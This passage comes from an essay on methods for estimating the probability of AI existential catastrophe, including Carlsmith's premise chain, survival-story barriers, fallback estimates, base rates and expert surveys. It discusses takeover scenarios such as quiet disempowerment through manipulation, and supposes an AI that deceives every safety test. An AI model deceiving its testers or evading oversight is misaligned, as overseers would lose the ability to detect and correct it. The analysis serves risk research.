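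A small survey provides a better test. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay entered in a contest on the future of AI, asked 42 people questions modelled on Carlsmith's premises and also asked them directly for the overall risk. They were told to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence, and the question had no deadline. The direct answers averaged 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the separate steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 people who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

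Splitting the question therefore lowered the result by a fifth to a quarter, as Yudkowsky would predict, but did not bring it near zero. Even this may overstate the effect. If people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about the others, multiplying group averages gives too low a figure even when no individual has made a mistake. But people who answer both kinds of question on one form may adjust their answers to agree, which would hide part of the effect.

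### Disaster by many routes

A chain also gives too low a figure if some of its steps are optional, and Carlsmith accepts that some of his are. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives of the second premise, or deploy them by accident. The workshop participants discussed a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which might bypass the fourth premise by never causing a trillion dollars of visible damage. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and he describes the product as a lower bound.

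Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks the correction should be far larger. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, praises the report but calls its 5% estimate much too low. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's chain with a 2022 essay by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough to cause an existential catastrophe. On that view, survival requires several things to all go right. For example, researchers might have to solve the technical problem, every leading developer might have to use the solution, and governments might have to restrain anyone who refused.

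The choice between these structures can matter more than the individual estimates. The next table shows a case in which four things might go wrong, each independently of the others.

| Chance that each goes wrong | Risk if catastrophe needs all four | Risk if any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 94% |
| 90% | 66% | 99.99% |

Someone who lists routes to disaster can make the multiple-stage mistake in reverse. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster, but if the true figure for each is 3%, the chance is 26%. A long list of small dangers, each slightly exaggerated, can therefore make an unlikely disaster look probable. Related failures change the result here too. If the four things in the table always go wrong together, the chance of disaster falls from 34% to 10%. Someone who argues for many routes also has to show that each is enough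 to cause disaster. One reader of the 2022 essay complained that it mostly states Soares's beliefs and offers few mechanisms.

Soares's disagreement with Carlsmith seems to be only partly about the structure of the argument. For roughly the same three premises as in Carlsmith's short version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, while Carlsmith's equally long chain gave 5%. Most of the gap comes from the second and third premises, to which Carlsmith gives 35% and 20%. Soares expects civilization to respond incompetently, and he thinks that few systems would be powerful enough to cause an alarming accident and still weak enough for people to correct. Those are claims about the world, and counting the stages differently won't settle them.

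### Starting from survival

Most conjunctive arguments start from catastrophe and ask what it would take. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival. They describe four barriers, any one of which would save humanity:

- Scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
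- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy it.

If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It rises to about 66% if each has a 90% chance of failing, and falls to 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 10% estimates unreasonably confident. They argue that the risk is probably at least 5%, because even someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the first two barriers will hold would need to give the other two a combined chance of more than 75% to get below 5%.

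Listing survival stories starts from how humanity might survive rather than how it might be destroyed, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Both methods multiply the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong, and in both, humanity escapes if any one of those things doesn't happen. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, explains that an argument for doom tends to give too low a figure because it leaves out other ways of being destroyed, whereas a list of survival stories tends to give too high a figure because it leaves out other ways of surviving. His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, perhaps none of them on humanity's side, which prevent one another from taking over. He recommends using the first method for a lower bound and the second for an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound,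 at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons he might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but they think he is unlikely to stay away for a reason that isn't on it. This comparison seems to make their method look more reliable than it is. People have much less reason to trust a list of ways humanity could survive superhuman AI, because they have long experience of friends missing parties and no experience of surviving such AI.

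Dung's bounds also hold only if the estimates behind them are sound and concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% is for disempowerment by 2070. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's 6.25% is for "doom" over the next few thousand years, which covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not the loss of political control alone. The two figures therefore can't serve as the ends of one range.

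The barriers may also share weaknesses. Engineers call this kind of layered protection a Swiss cheese model, because an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layers by comparing a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The ten together leave a risk of only one in ten billion. But if there is even a 1% chance of something that defeats all ten at once, such as an AI system that has learned to deceive every test, the risk is at least 1%. Multiplying conditional probabilities handles this correctly in principle, provided the forecaster recognizes that if three barriers have failed, the fourth is probably more likely to fail too.

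Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) criticizes such "linear" models, arguing that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than one might first think. Apart from that argument, the figure such a person reaches depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she gives each barrier an equal chance of holding or failing, she gets 6.25%. If she treats the four survival stories and doom as five equally likely outcomes, she gets 20%, and if she considers only survival and doom, she gets 50%. The principle of indifference caused the same problem for counting arguments, and a forecaster needs information about the barriers themselves to avoid it.

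Grossi adds that any such estimate is subject to what he calls option uncertainty and state-space uncertainty. Option uncertainty usually means not knowing what would follow from a given choice, and state-space uncertainty usually means not knowing whether one's list of possible situations is complete. The missing survival stories are an example of state-space uncertainty. A forecaster can't tell from either kind whether to raise or lower her estimate.

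### When each step is a range

Nobody knows that a premise has a probability of exactly 40%, so *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* replaces the single figure for each step with a distribution, meaning a range of possible values with a probability for each. It builds these distributions from the survey answers. Its main estimate is a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the survey averages. It also concludes that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%.

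As a simplified example of how the gap arises, suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and a forecaster thinks the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps with a 90% chance | How likely this is | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 72.9% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 8.1% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.9% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.1% |

One improbable step makes the whole chain improbable, so the risk is 8.1% or lower in seven cases out of eight. The average risk, however, is 12.5%, the same figure the forecaster would have got by multiplying three 50% probabilities together.

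Her probability of catastrophe should be 12.5%, and nearly three quarters of that comes from the worst row. The risk in her world is probably lower than 12.5%, but that is no reason to lower her answer, just as the forecaster had no reason to lower the 20% estimate because it would probably fall. The essay's 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds (for *n* values, the *n*th root of their product). In this example, that method would give about 3.2%. It may be a reasonable way to pool different people's forecasts, but it doesn't give the probability that one person should hold if the distribution describes her own uncertainty.

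The result also depends on how the steps are related. Carlsmith notes that drawing each probability separately from a range misses some correlations between them. If the three steps in the example were either all at 10% or all at 90%, the average risk would be 36.5% rather than 12.5%. When the essay appeared, a reader also objected that its argument works best for models like Carlsmith's, in which every step must occur for catastrophe to follow. If any one of several failures were enough, a single high probability would make the total risk high, and dangerous worlds would be over-represented instead. The essay's author replied that people who see many routes to catastrophe had offered philosophical arguments but no model he could use. He had searched two online forums and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews with new numbers for it.

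Despite these objections, such a forecast still lacks resilience, because new information about a single step can change it a lot. In the example, learning that one step has only a 10% chance would cut the forecast from 12.5% to 2.5%, and learning that it has a 90% chance would raise it to 22.5%. The essay recommends spending much more effort on finding out which kind of world we live in, and suggests that the best early indicator is whether it is easy to give AI systems the goals their developers intend. It doesn't claim that a 1.6% risk is negligible. The author compares it to the risk of dying while donating bone marrow to save a stranger, and says he would have to think very hard before accepting it.

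### Models instead of tallies

In 2023 the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) published an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument as an example of what it called a model-based approach. Users enter their own probabilities and see the result. The software also separates uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement among experts, which is extreme in this field. The project's members say that two experts may assign 15% and 80% to the same premise, whereas meteorologists seldom differ so much about tomorrow's rain.

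Some proponents of modeling hope that a model will get people to argue about particular assumptions rather than defend a side. They cite as a precedent a decades-long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off the Californian coast. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of the 22 organizations involved agreed on one plan, which the state then wrote into law. This is some evidence that models can help opponents agree on what to do, but little evidence about the accuracy of a forecast of AI catastrophe, because choosing a plan for the platforms didn't require predicting an unprecedented event.

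MTAIR rejects the simpler method of counting the arguments on each side, because the arguments almost always share assumptions. If five arguments for danger all assume that AI systems will pursue long-term goals, they would all lose most of their force if that assumption were false. The arguments also can't all go into a single chain, because they often rely on incompatible ideas of how AI will develop. The project instead plans to treat different models, and general doubts about whether such forecasts are reliable, as competing experts. Workshop participants thought that Carlsmith's chain leans towards optimism because it gives humanity so many chances to escape. But they advised against simply switching to a model in which humanity survives only if everything goes right, which would lean towards pessimism.

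### Which steps should lower a forecast

A step should lower a forecast if it could still fail after all the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems would go from causing a trillion dollars of damage to disempowering everyone, is such a step. He expects that serious damage would lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. These responses might contain the problem in time. This step lowers his forecast from 13.5% to 5.4%, and the forecast would need the same reduction even if he had not listed the step as a separate premise.

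Other reductions come only from how someone divided the argument. A step that follows almost automatically from the one before should have a probability close to 100%, and a forecaster who never goes above 80% will get a lower answer each time she adds such a step. She should also leave out of the product any step that catastrophe could bypass, unless she adds the probability of the other routes. She can check for such errors by merging two steps, or splitting one, and estimating again. If the total changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

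A long chain of steps does make a forecast sensitive to small errors. If Carlsmith's first five probabilities were all a fifth higher, his 5% would become 12.8%, and if they were all a fifth lower, it would become 1.7%. This is a good reason to think his estimate has little resilience, but it doesn't show that the estimate is too high.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps already accounts for how many there are. A reader who accepts all six of Carlsmith's figures but lowers the resulting 5% because six steps seem like a lot is counting the same doubts twice. She might still worry that the whole argument misdescribes the problem. Carlsmith shares that worry, since he suspects that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong, but he tried to allow for it when he chose the figures. Anyone who adopts them should be careful not to lower the estimate for it again.

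## What should a forecast fall back on if its argument may be wrong?

An argument that puts a probability on catastrophe does so on the assumption that the argument itself is right. A forecaster who isn't sure of that needs a second number, the probability she would hold if the argument proved unsound. This is her fallback estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the rule for combining the two. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

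P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The argument supplies P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. The fallback estimate is P(X | not A), the probability of X if it is not. "Sound" here means only that the argument's theory, model and calculations are good enough to rely on.

Ord and colleagues had in mind reports that put tiny probabilities on disasters. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a serious flaw. If it does have one, she thinks the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so her overall probability should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

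The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point without the formula in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), which distinguishes the confidence an argument produces internally from the confidence a person should have after allowing for errors in it. He imagines a reader who knows nothing about an election except that a model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Programmers introduce bugs and website staff swap two candidates' names far more often than once in a billion times, so the reader should be much less confident than that figure implies.

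Alexander argues that if the model is worthless, the reader should return to the roughly 50% chance she would have given the incumbent without it, even if a bug could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. In a lottery with a billion players, by contrast, the fallback estimate is the same as the original. Bob's chance is still one in a billion even if we may have misunderstood how the lottery works, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour him than anyone else.

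### Three cases

The next table applies the formula to two forecasters who doubt an alarming argument and one who slightly doubts a reassuring one.

| Probability if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Fallback estimate | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1% | 15.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the argument contributes 0.3 × 50%, or 15 percentage points, and the fallback contributes 0.7 × 1%, or 0.7 percentage points. In the second row, the argument still contributes 15 points, but the fallback contributes 21. In the third row, a 10% chance of error raises the forecast about fiftyfold, and nearly all of the resulting 0.5% comes from the fallback.

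Discounting an argument therefore moves a forecast towards the fallback estimate, which can be higher or lower than the argument's figure. If the first forecaster's fallback were 70%, her doubts about the argument for 50% would raise her forecast to 64%. Someone who cuts a 50% forecast to 15% because the argument for it is speculative has assumed a fallback of zero, perhaps without noticing.

The fallback matters more when she trusts the argument less. In the first two rows, adding ten points to the fallback raises the forecast by seven, while adding ten to the argument's figure raises it by only three. Ord and colleagues considered the correction unimportant for moderately high probabilities, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, but they were thinking of arguments that fail perhaps one time in a thousand. Many arguments about advanced AI are much less reliable, so the fallback matters for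 them at every level of risk.

The formula is designed for arguments that deliver a complete probability, such as Carlsmith's chain of premises. A likelihood ratio is easier to use for an argument that only adds one piece of evidence. In the table, both forecasters trust the argument equally, but going from 1% to 15.7% takes about 4.2 bits of evidence, while going from 30% to 36% takes about 0.4. The amounts differ because both forecasters should adopt 50% if the argument is sound, whatever they believed before. By contrast, news that an AI system had deceived its testers would only multiply the odds each of them already held.

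### How often arguments fail

To use the formula, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the argument is to be sound, and her own sense of certainty is a poor guide. According to *Probability and Predictions*, people who say they are 99% sure of their answer to a trivia question are wrong about 20% of the time, and those who claim a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong about 5% of the time.

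Retractions of scientific papers give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Longer arguments also have more steps that could contain an error. An influential analysis of whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven could destroy the Earth used about 30 steps to arrive at a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

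That analysis did have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would have been alive to observe it. The collider had been running for five years before the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out. They corrected for it and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the analysis's reassuring conclusion still held.

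The chance that a safety argument is flawed is therefore not the same as the chance of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing something like a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment for another accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, was wrong. It uses this as a ceiling on the risk, which would be that high only if disaster were certain whenever the assessment was wrong.

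Ord and colleagues recommend looking for errors separately in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction that provided most of the explosion's energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Arguments about AI catastrophe seldom involve difficult calculations, so their errors are more likely to lie in the theory or the model. For example, the concepts of a "goal" or "intelligence" may not describe future systems well.

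A second argument can make the fallback matter less, provided it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, there is a 1% chance that both are. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in sequence. They argued that any black holes it made should evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black holes should at least keep their electric charge, which they would have to lose to be more dangerous than those that cosmic rays produce naturally. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays should already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

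The fallback estimate is harder to obtain than the chance of a flaw, and Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be for the collider. In their example, society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They think claiming so low a figure without a substantive argument would be too bold.

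The fallback also depends on how the argument might fail. An argument for AI catastrophe could be unsound because powerful systems are harder to build than its premises imply, which would lower the risk, or because it omits some routes to catastrophe, which would raise it. The forecaster should fall back on the average risk across these possibilities, still taking into account any other arguments that don't share the flaw.

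### The historical rate of human extinction

One option is to fall back on the historical rate of human extinction. Because humanity has never gone extinct, the record can rule out high rates. Some sceptics infer that the rate is zero, which the record can't establish.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assume that the extinction rate μ is the same every year, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so they regard the true risk as almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Over a century, these limits are about 0.7% and 0.1%.

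The record may be biased because only survivors can examine it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If extinctions were frequent, the few species that survived to do science would mostly be those that developed it quickly, so they would have short histories, unlike humans. In the simplest model, allowing for this bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The record would become uninformative only if science had to take almost the full 200,000 years, which the researchers find implausible.

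These limits cover only natural hazards, which is a more serious problem for AI forecasts. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they give no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face. Applying their one-in-ten test to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapons would rule out only annual risks above about 2.8%. An annual risk just below that would leave humanity about a 6% chance of lasting another century. Superhuman AI does not exist yet, so there is no survival record to apply the test to.

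*Extinction of the human species* gives other reasons to think extinction unlikely: a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across a huge range of environments, leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat attempts to respond. But it also predicts that new technology will make more devastating weapons possible. And being spread across the planet protects humanity much less against a permanent loss of power than against extinction. The historical rate is a good fallback for asteroids and supervolcanoes but a poor one for AI.

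### New technologies and new species

A forecaster could instead look at how often events resembling the arrival of advanced AI have led to extinction, but the estimate depends heavily on which events are chosen. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, gives two examples. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed humanity, which suggests an extinction rate of about 0%. Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* from *Homo habilis*, and says that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

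The rule used earlier for coins gives less extreme answers. No catastrophes in 100 inventions becomes 1/102, or about 1%, and 12 displacements in 12 cases becomes 13/14, or about 93%. If an argument implies a 50% probability and a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of being sound, the resulting forecast is 15.7% with the first fallback and 80% with the second.

Neither reference class closely matches AI. *Wizards and prophets of AI* objects to grouping AI with earlier technologies, because a rogue AI would be the first technology to oppose us with its own model of the world and its own plans. Human ingenuity has overcome many natural problems, but a rogue AI could be ingenious too. The comparison with species shares the weaknesses of the gorilla analogy and has others. Some earlier species evolved into later ones, so they weren't wiped out. The dozen cases also come from one branch of the evolutionary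 tree, so they provide less evidence than a dozen unrelated ones would.

People on LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", since each side can always answer the other's comparison with one of its own. Alexander concludes that choosing a base rate is as hard as thinking about the question in any other way. That seems right if a forecaster wants to rely on a single class, but she can instead divide her confidence between classes. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the technology comparison is the better guide and a 10% chance that the species comparison is, her fallback estimate is about 10%. If she also cuts the species figure from 93% to 20%, because the cases are so loosely described, it is about 3%. These numbers are judgments, but stating them lets other people see which ones they dispute.

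### An even split

When no reference class seems suitable, some people fall back on 50%. Alexander recommends this for statements we are totally uncertain about, such as the answer to "are bloxors greeblic?" Someone who doesn't know what either word means has no reason to think no is more likely than yes.

This is the principle of indifference again, and as with the four survival stories, the result depends on how a forecaster divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who divides the outcomes of a die roll into "six" and "not six" and considers them equally likely gives a six a probability of 50%, overlooking that "not six" covers five faces.

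Alexander himself uses this objection against people who want a low number. He imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. The aliens might kill everyone, but they might also be peaceful traders, scientists, missionaries or long dead. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and counts them equally, the chance of extinction is 1%, and inventing more possibilities could lower it to below 0.5%. The calculation fails because the possibilities aren't equally specific or equally likely. But the 50% rule is the same calculation with two possibilities, so the same objection applies once we know anything about what the statement means.

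An even split soon leads to contradictions when applied to AI. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an AI catastrophe by 2050 because she has no idea, and 50% to one by 2100 for the same reason. She has then left no chance that the first such catastrophe happens in the fifty years between. If she also gives 50% each to AI, nuclear war and an engineered plague as the cause of humanity's eventual extinction, her probabilities add up to 150%. Alexander's own estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is 33%, so he evidently doesn't treat it as a question we know nothing about.

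A weaker version of the idea is that nobody should give a probability close to 0% or 100% without a very good argument, but ignorance alone doesn't justify this limit any more than it justifies a middling fallback. In *AGB's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, AGB suspects that such limits come partly from the habit of using percentages. If people expressed probabilities in millionths, 990,000 might not seem like the natural place to become cautious. AGB also points out that the probabilities of real future events are often well below 0.01% or well above 99.99%. Someone who gives every unlikely-sounding event at least a 1% chance will expect too many of them to happen.

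### The median of experts

A forecaster can fall back on a survey of people who know more than she does. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, according to Kauk, the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median in the 2024 wave was 10%. If an argument for 50% has a 30% chance of being sound, falling back on these three figures gives forecasts of 18.5%, 26% and 22%. These forecasts differ fairly little compared with those from the other candidate fallbacks, which is one attraction of using a survey.

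The answer depends much more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that asked the audience of a talk on the subject an adapted version of the same question. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys. Few people would fall back on this audience's estimate rather than the researchers', even if they doubt the researchers' skill at forecasting. Grey and Segerie add that there is no standard method for making such estimates. People combine guesses about the speed of progress, the difficulty of controlling AI and the quality of government in different ways, and a median hides those differences.

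Falling back on expert estimates may also count the argument twice. The fallback should be the probability if the argument is unsound, but the experts have probably heard the argument, and their estimates may already include it. Suppose a typical expert answers 5% because she thinks an argument for 20% has a one-in-five chance of being sound. The argument then contributes 4 of her 5 percentage points. The remaining point comes from the four-in-five chance that it is unsound, so her fallback is 1.25%. Someone who doubts the same argument but falls back on 5% counts it twice. To avoid this, surveys would need to ask experts what probability they would give if a particular argument were unsound.

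A survey median is still useful to someone who has no time to examine the arguments, or who suspects her own judgment is unusual. She should use it as an overall forecast or a check on one, and be more careful about using it as the fallback for an argument the experts already know.

### The burden of proof

Many sceptics would skip the search for a fallback and say that the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe should stay very low until whoever predicts it has proved it. This is somewhat plausible, because most dramatic predictions about new technology have no good evidence behind them, and a person who believed every one she couldn't refute would believe a lot of nonsense.

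Tyler Cowen's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) gives a version of the sceptic's case. Nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels when their use began, and Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario, including existential catastrophe, "pretty unlikely". He also thinks arguing about the subject makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will continue to hold together. He doesn't conclude that nobody should work on the problem, and he has funded some of that work himself.

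Alexander calls the step from "we can't predict this" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. He considers three assumptions that might fill the gap in Cowen's argument. Perhaps Cowen starts from a low base rate, but then he has to explain why he chose the right reference class. He may instead be dividing the future into many scenarios and giving each a small probability, which fails for the same reason as it did for the starship. Or perhaps he assumes that an unproven danger has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this last assumption to a mistake made early in the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the virus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, even though there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

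Cowen may well be right that any specific scenario is unlikely, but we can't infer the total probability of catastrophe from that. If there are a hundred scenarios with a probability of 1% each and thirty of them end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. Each specific way for things to go well is unlikely too. His remark that destruction is easy to describe is more useful, because it is a reason to lower the likelihood ratio of a persuasive story about doom, but it doesn't provide a fallback estimate.

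According to a comment on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. The formula gives the same result, as long as both groups have a fallback between their two forecasts. If they also disagree about the fallback, more uncertainty could leave them as far apart as before.

Alexander accepts that some claims should start with a low probability. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he assumes that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. That low starting point comes from a base rate that nobody disputes. A sceptic about AI can argue similarly, for example from the long record of harmless inventions, but she then has to defend the comparison. People worried about AI sometimes ask sceptics for evidence that AI won't kill everyone. They are assuming a high starting probability,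 and they have to defend that too.

Part of the confusion comes from the law, where a burden of proof is a rule for making decisions, not for estimating probabilities. A jury that thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should acquit him, because the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than releasing a guilty one. The jurors still think he is probably guilty. Governments might demand strong evidence before they restrict AI, or before they allow it, but neither rule would be evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

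### Which figure to report

Two people can agree about an argument, how likely it is to be sound, and what to fall back on if it isn't, and still publish very different numbers. AI researcher Richard Ngo's *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* attributes many misunderstandings about AI risk to this. "Knightian" uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, usually means uncertainty that can't be quantified. Ngo uses the term for possible flaws or gaps in a person's picture of the world that they can't account for directly.

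People following inside view norms report the probability their model produces, while those following Knightian norms first adjust it for unknown flaws in the model. For example, someone following Knightian norms might be unable to imagine any future in which humans and aliens cooperate, but still report a 10% or 30% chance of cooperation because she doesn't trust her imagination on the subject.

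Ngo gives several reasons for such an adjustment. A question can turn out to be ambiguous. Someone who asked a century ago whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years probably hadn't considered whether digital people would count. A question can also be confused, like asking how heavy phlogiston is. The answer may also be something the forecaster can't yet conceive of. People trying to predict two hundred years ago which science would be moving fastest in 2023 would have assigned probability to physics, chemistry and perhaps some imagined future sciences, but hardly any to computer science.

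Ngo illustrates the misunderstanding with a short dialogue. One person puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 90%, and the other replies that nobody can be so confident about something unprecedented. The first says he has thought about it a great deal and sees hardly any ways to survive, the second repeats that nobody can forecast that well, and both become frustrated. The first person was giving the probability according to his model, but the second thought the 90% also allowed for the model being wrong. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky. He advises people to say "I see very few plausible paths to survival" instead of "we're all going to die", and to mention when a figure doesn't account for unknown flaws in their model.

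Forecasters can also adjust a figure in a misleading way. Ngo would ideally like people to state three numbers: the chance that a claim is true, the chance that it is false, and the share they can't assign. In practice, he admits, people often add the unassigned share to one side, so that whichever claim they think has the burden of proof gets none of it. He calls this unprincipled. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is flawed in some unknown way. She then has 54% for catastrophe, 6% for survival and 40% unassigned. Following that practice, she would report a 54% chance of catastrophe if she thinks predictions of catastrophe carry the burden of proof, and 94% if she thinks predictions of survival do. In the formula, these answers amount to fallbacks of zero and 100%, and she is unlikely to believe either. With a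 fallback of 10%, her forecast would be 58%.

Some commenters on Ngo's post doubted that the disagreement is mainly about communication. One thought that Cowen and Yudkowsky differ over how to reason about new technology, and would still differ if they phrased their claims more carefully. Ngo accepted that there are such deep disagreements, but he wasn't sure that they matter much once people discuss the details of AI. Another commenter said that his uncertainty makes him more pessimistic, because if we can't predict when AI systems will come to understand their own situation, it will be hard to make them safe in time. This is his reason for a high fallback in the formula.

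Commenters also disagreed about whether a forecaster can do better than a general allowance for error. One recommended naming the circumstances in which a model would fail, such as AI systems proving unable to speed up AI research. Ngo replied that he meant a more basic uncertainty, which includes whether a concept like AI "bootstrapping" itself will turn out to mean anything useful. He suggests judging how large this uncertainty is from the kind of support a model has, such as how long the person who holds it has studied the subject and how many of its predictions have come true. By that standard, most models that predict AI catastrophe need a large allowance for error, as do most that predict everything will turn out well.

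A reader who doesn't know whether a forecast already allows for doubts about its argument can easily discount it twice. Suppose a forecaster's model gives 90%, she thinks the model has an even chance of being sound, and her fallback is 4%. She reports 47%. If a reader with the same doubts and the same fallback mistakes the 47% for the model's output, he will reduce it to 25.5%. *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a similar danger when people adjust their estimates towards those of their peers and others then combine the results. It recommends distinguishing one's probability "by my lights" from one's probability "all things considered", and suggests that the first is usually more helpful to publish. But readers of a forecast of AI catastrophe can't work out the second from the first unless the forecaster also publishes her fallback.

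## Do many weak arguments add up to a strong case?

The fallback formula deals with one argument at a time, but most people who worry about advanced AI have several reasons, and few would claim that any one of them settles the matter. Suppose a forecaster starts at 5% and hears six arguments for catastrophe, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Any one of them alone would raise her forecast to about 7%. If the six are independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated, she can multiply the ratios:

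1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 11.4

Her odds rise from 1:19 to 11.4:19, which takes her probability from 5% to about 37%. The six arguments together provide about 3.5 bits of evidence, though each one alone barely moves the forecast.

Suppose she then finds that the six are really two arguments, each put in three ways. The combined ratio is now 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25, and her forecast falls from 37% to about 11%. The drop comes entirely from how the arguments are related, which she can't learn by judging each one separately.

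One rule covers both cases:

combined ratio = ratio of the first argument × ratio of the second, given the first

As with the steps in Carlsmith's chain, each ratio after the first has to be conditional on the earlier arguments. If the second argument only restates the first, its ratio is 1, because someone who has heard the first learns nothing new from it. Most real arguments overlap partly. If the first argument has a ratio of 1.5 and the other five each have a ratio of 1.2 given the ones before, the combined ratio is about 3.7 and the forecast is 16%.

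### Finding the overlap

A forecaster can look for overlap by asking which arguments would all fail if one assumption were false. The table shows the results for six common arguments about AI.

| Argument for catastrophe | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Most goals that fit an AI's training are bad | AI systems do not pursue goals of their own |
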